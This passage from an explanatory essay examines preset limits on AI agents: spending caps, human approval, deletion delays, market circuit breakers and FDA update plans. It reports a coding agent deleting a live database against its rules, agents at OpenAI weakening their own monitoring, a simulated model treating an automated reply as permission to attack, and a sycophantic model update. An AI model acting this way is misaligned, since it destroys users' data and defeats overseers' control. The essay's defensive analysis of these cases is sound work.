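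His remedy is to estimate the cost of each call before making it and refuse any call that might exceed the budget. In one test with a tight budget, all 30 baseline runs overspent, and none of the 30 runs with this check did. A further 160 runs, with the models' answers set to vary by different amounts, produced no overspending and no false refusals. For a single agent, a four-line counter kept to the budget as reliably as his specialised library of more than 1,000 lines. The simple part of a limit may therefore provide most of the benefit.

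These results measure spending but not whether the agent finished the task. An agent that runs out of money halfway through has stayed within its budget but still failed the customer.

The software can't know the exact cost of a call in advance, so Khan's default method sets aside four to six times the actual cost. A service that runs 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 each spends $500 a day but has to reserve about $3,000. A more accurate estimate reduces the reserve almost to the actual cost, but adds between 0.9 and 1.7 seconds to each call. The guarantee fails for models that produce hidden reasoning, because providers charge for hidden tokens that the usual limit on output does not cover. For these models, developers need limits that the provider enforces.

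Human approval can cover harms that are hard to count, but people are unreliable at checking a long series of harmless requests. In a report for the US Navy, *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Kroll and Berzins (2022) point out that human supervisors of automated systems are often ineffective. Supervisors rely too much on the automation, tire of frequent alarms, misunderstand what the system is doing and lose skills they seldom practise.

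If an agent asks for approval 300 times a day and one request in 10,000 is harmful, the reviewer sees a harmful request about once a month, by which time approving has become a habit. If only irreversible acts need approval, and there are three a day, the reviewer can examine each one properly. The approval must also come from a person the agent can't imitate or bypass. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulation, GPT-6 Astra sometimes treated an automated reply as permission to attack.

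### Which limit was missing when an agent deleted a database?

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gives a first-hand account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent was doing a routine job in a test copy of the system. When its login details didn't match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an access key and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the key to manage web addresses, but the key also let the agent delete the live database. The deletion took nine seconds. The recent backups seemed to have gone too, because the hosting company, Railway, stored them in the same volume.

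The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, then spent the day helping his customers reconstruct the rest from payment records, calendars and emails.

The agent's instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system. A model's later account of its reasons may be wrong, but the rule in its context didn't stop the agent from breaking it. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing" and that limits have to be built into the services that agents use.

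Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, and his account differs from Crane's on permissions. Crane wrote that customers could not restrict what Railway's keys allowed. Abdelwahab lists narrower keys, including some for a single project, and says the key in this case had the widest access available. But he accepts that the process for creating keys didn't make the choice obvious. Customers often won't use narrower keys if they have to find them for themselves, so the access a key has by default matters as much as the narrower options.

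Both accounts agree that the deletion took effect at once. Anyone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the interface for programs had no such delay. Railway has since added one. The delay was probably the most important missing limit, because it would have made the deletion reversible whoever ordered it and whichever key they used. A key with narrower permissions would have blocked this agent, but not one whose work required permission to delete. A rate limit would not have helped, because a single request did all the damage.

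Railway eventually recovered the data. Abdelwahab writes that the company also keeps disaster backups elsewhere, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports that Crane later confirmed the recovery. The lasting loss was therefore much smaller than his post suggests, although the rental firms had already spent a Saturday without their records.

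Railway already had a suitable limit on its website, but the agent reached the database by a route that lacked it. Abdelwahab recommends a newer interface with a fixed set of tools and claims that an agent using it can't go rogue. That claim is too strong, because an agent can still misuse a permitted tool. Restricting the tools and delaying deletion on every route would protect data better than either measure alone.

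### Evidence from stock-market halts

Automatic halts have a longer record in financial markets than in AI. US exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again at 13%, unless the fall comes late in the day. A 20% fall stops trading until the next day. The May 2010 crash did not trigger a market-wide halt because the thresholds were higher then. The first was 10%, and the market was down about 9% at its lowest point.

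The current thresholds had their first real test in March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when trading stopped at the 7% threshold on four days within two weeks. On three of those days the market closed lower than when trading stopped, with a loss of 12% on the worst day. On the fourth it recovered slightly and closed about 5% down. The market never reached the 13% threshold.

A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that the trading halts had calmed the market without causing harm, though the exchanges were partly judging their own rules. The evidence is consistent with the halts having helped, but we can't know how far prices would have fallen without them.

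China had a worse experience with market-wide halts, which began there in January 2016. They stopped trading for 15 minutes after a fall of 5%, and for the rest of the day after a fall of 7%. The market reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first trading day of the year, and again on 7 January, when shares traded for less than half an hour in total. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

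Critics argued that the halts had hastened the selling. Once a fall nears the threshold, anyone who wants to sell that day has a reason to hurry, and their selling pushes prices closer to the halt. Economists call this the magnet effect. China's regulator said the halts were not the main cause of the falls, but accepted that they had some magnet effect. Investors were also worried about the currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders, so four days of trading are too few to separate the causes.

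The design of the limits may explain the difference between the two countries. When trading resumed in China, another fall of about two percentage points would close the market for the day. In the United States, prices could fall another six percentage points before the next halt, which would also last only 15 minutes. The number and spacing of thresholds, and what happens at each one, may matter as much as having a limit at all.

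An AI agent can also react to an approaching limit if its context shows how much money or time remains. It may not rush as investors did, but developers could test for this by giving it the same task with different amounts remaining and comparing the risks it takes. They could also hide the remaining amount, but the agent would then be more likely to run out halfway through something important.

### Limits on updates

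Caps and halts restrict what a system does, but developers and regulators can also restrict how it changes, which would help with faults that arrive in an update. For example, a manufacturer normally has to apply to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. For software that learns from new data, this could mean a new application for every important update.

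Since a change in the law in December 2022, the FDA has had explicit authority to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again. FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a plan for AI contain three parts:

- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining the system, testing it and releasing the update
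- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they affect one another

A manufacturer generally needs a new application for any significant change outside the plan. The plan therefore limits the range of updates much as a safe set limits the range of states.

How far a system can decline under a fixed limit depends on which version each update is compared with. Suppose a program detects 92% of tumours, and its plan lets each update lose up to one percentage point compared with the previous version. After ten updates, detection could fall to 82% without any update breaking the rule. If the plan sets the limit relative to the original version instead, detection can't fall below 91%.

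The manufacturer also needs a test set large enough to detect the change it has promised to prevent. With 500 tumours, a measured rate of 92% has a margin of error of about 2.4 percentage points either way, which is too wide to enforce a one-point limit. Reducing the margin to half a point would take about 11,000 tumours. For rare conditions, a limit this strict may be impossible to check before release.

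A language model's developer could adopt a similar plan. Before training an update, it could specify which behaviours may change, by how much, and which results would block the release. A plan that limited sycophancy might have stopped the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. However, a general-purpose assistant has so many uses that a plan could cover only a sample of its behaviour, whereas a program that reads medical scans has one main task with answers that doctors can check.

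### What gets past a limit

The same problem affects every preset limit. Researchers can sometimes show that any behaviour within certain bounds will be safe, but Kroll and Berzins warn that such claims rest on assumptions that are hard to validate and may stop being true. The £1,000 limit rests on the assumption that refunds are the main way the agent can lose money. If the company later lets the agent issue vouchers, it may lose much more than £1,000 even though the limit still holds. The limit might even add to these losses, because an agent that can't pay a refund may offer the customer a voucher instead.

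A daily cap also allows slow losses. An agent that wrongly refunds £999 every day never reaches the cap, but costs the company almost £365,000 a year. A monthly cap of £5,000 would stop this on the sixth day of each month, though it would also stop legitimate refunds in a busy month. Companies can base a longer-term limit on their records of ordinary use, as long as the records don't already include the fault.

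Capping each agent's spending may do little to limit the total. A company running 1,000 refund agents, each with its own £1,000 cap, can lose £1 million in a day. A shared cap solves this only if the software keeps an accurate count. Khan tested a common mistake, much like that of the purchasing agents that overdrew their account, in which several agents check a shared budget before any has recorded its spending. The agents exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Three corrected versions, including one with a lock that makes agents take turns, never exceeded it in 30 runs each.

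The company could instead divide the £1,000 between ten agents in advance. Total spending would then stay within the limit even if the agents never communicated, but one agent might run out while the others had money to spare. Limits on other kinds of harm are harder to divide. The agents on the message board behind the Hugging Face attack each sent only about 60 messages and files on average, which might have looked harmless coming from any one agent.

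Each added restriction can make a system less useful. Users may respond by giving an agent wider permissions than it needs, or by approving its requests without reading them, which weakens the protection. Developers can avoid some of this by making restrictions stricter for actions that are harder to reverse. An agent could then edit drafts freely and send a few emails without approval, but its deletions would become final only after two days. The delay would usually do little harm, because users rarely need deleted data to disappear at once.

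Agents can also weaken a limit when enforcing it depends on their cooperation. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents on internal coding tasks had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour, according to ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The company did not yet know whether the agents were overzealous or inclined to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

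Either explanation calls for keeping the limit where the agent can't change it. An agent can misread an instruction to leave the monitoring on, or lose the instruction when its software compresses the context. If it has no permission to edit the monitoring code, a misreading does much less harm. This is difficult when the agent's job is to maintain the software that contains the limit. Someone then has to separate that code from the rest and have a person review any change to it, which slows some of the agent's work.
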